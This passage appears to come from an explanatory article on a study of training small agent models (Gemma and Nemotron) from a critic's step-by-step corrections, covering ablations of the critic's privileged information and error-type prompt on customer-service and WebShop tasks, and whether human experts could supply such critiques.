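Training on a stronger agent's complete runs was less reliable than CAFT. In customer service, it worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models and worse for Nemotron. On WebShop, it lowered all three small models' results to between 15% and 19%, below their results before training. The models had learned to search like the stronger model but not when to stop, so they kept searching until they ran out of turns.

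Zeng and colleagues also combined critiques with training on scores. They trained two versions of Nemotron on customer-service tasks, using 300 steps of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. The version that had first learned from critiques finished about five points ahead of the version trained on scores alone, and it took only about 60 steps to match the latter's best result. This was a single test with one model, but it suggests that developers can combine the two methods.

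### What the critic needed to know

In the main customer-service test, the critic had help from the privileged information about each task and from a detailed prompt describing the types of error to look for. These were actions on the wrong booking or order, skipped checks, incorrect or irreversible changes, and contradictions of the policy or the customer. Zeng and colleagues removed each kind of help and retrained the three smaller models on the new critiques.

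| Critic's help | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information and detailed prompt | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Privileged information only | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed prompt only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Neither | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |

Removing the privileged information but keeping the critic's detailed prompt lowered success by 7.5 points on average. Removing the detailed prompt but keeping the information lowered it by only 2.7 points, and most of that drop came from the weakest model. With the minimal prompt, the critic still had the airline's or shop's policy and only had to decide whether each step was a mistake.

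For the two small Gemma models, the quality of the critic's information also mattered more than the form of its feedback. They did worse with full CAFT from a critic without privileged information (34.2% and 44.7%) than with corrected actions alone from a critic that had it (35.9% and 49.7%). A critic without that information may explain its judgement well but still flag the wrong step.

This suggests that a list of error types won't make an uninformed reviewer into a good one. A reviewer who knows that "wrong fee" is a possible error still can't spot one without seeing the waiver. The results on rubrics support this too. Criteria based on reference answers beat those written without them, and a generic list did worse than criteria for the particular question. A review form should therefore probably show reviewers the policy, the tool results and the customer's request before they choose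 a category.

Sorting corrections may still be useful, because the experiment used the list only to guide the critic. Nobody labelled the finished critiques, chose a component to change or decided which future tasks the critiques applied to. A taxonomy may help more with those jobs than with finding mistakes.

The test also covered a narrow range of corrections. The critic was instructed to ignore the agent's private reasoning and to pass harmless or cosmetic variations, so the training data would lack most corrections of tone, many of format and all direct corrections of reasoning text. The results mainly concern wrong actions and policy breaches, which affect whether a task succeeds.

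The answer might have been different for WebShop, where the critic's prompt listed specific errors, such as repeating a search or buying before choosing a size, and suggested a repair for each. The list was much closer to a working taxonomy and accompanied the largest single gain, but Zeng and colleagues never tested WebShop without it.

They did test the agent with the critic still replacing its mistaken actions. On WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B needed 5.25 corrections per run before training and 2.82 afterwards, but its success rate with this help fell from 80% to 68%. The researchers suggest that the trained agent had learned to avoid the errors the critic recognised, and that the errors the critic missed had become more damaging. A list of error types could therefore leave gaps in what an agent learns.

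### What the results suggest about human experts

Because privileged information is important, people may be able to give useful critiques. A customer knows what they wanted, and an airline supervisor knows about a waiver issued that morning. Either could explain a mistake that a more capable model would miss because it lacked those facts, even if they couldn't do the whole job better than the agent.

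But the experiment doesn't show how well human critiques would work. The critic had the exact sequence of correct actions, which a person reviewing a real conversation rarely has. It also judged every step of every run in a consistent style. The WebShop training set alone contained 1,600 runs. Specialists in the earlier study of customer-service agents needed 20 minutes per run to label failures, and at that rate reviewing the whole set would take more than 500 hours.

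Human comments are also more varied. Scheurer and colleagues found that 100 comments from paid annotators did not produce the improvement that 100 of the researchers' own comments had. The researchers suspect this was partly because their own comments often described what a better summary should contain, while the annotators' comments took many forms.

Experts may therefore get more done by writing or checking criteria, as Bansal and colleagues' experts did with about 100 examples, and letting a model apply them to thousands of runs. But anything the criteria miss would then go unchecked in every run.

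Zeng and colleagues suggest that CAFT could eventually learn from users' corrections as they arrive. Such a system would need to check each correction and work out how broadly it applies before training on it. A user can find and edit an overly broad rule in a memory file, but a developer can't simply delete one that training has spread through a model's parameters.
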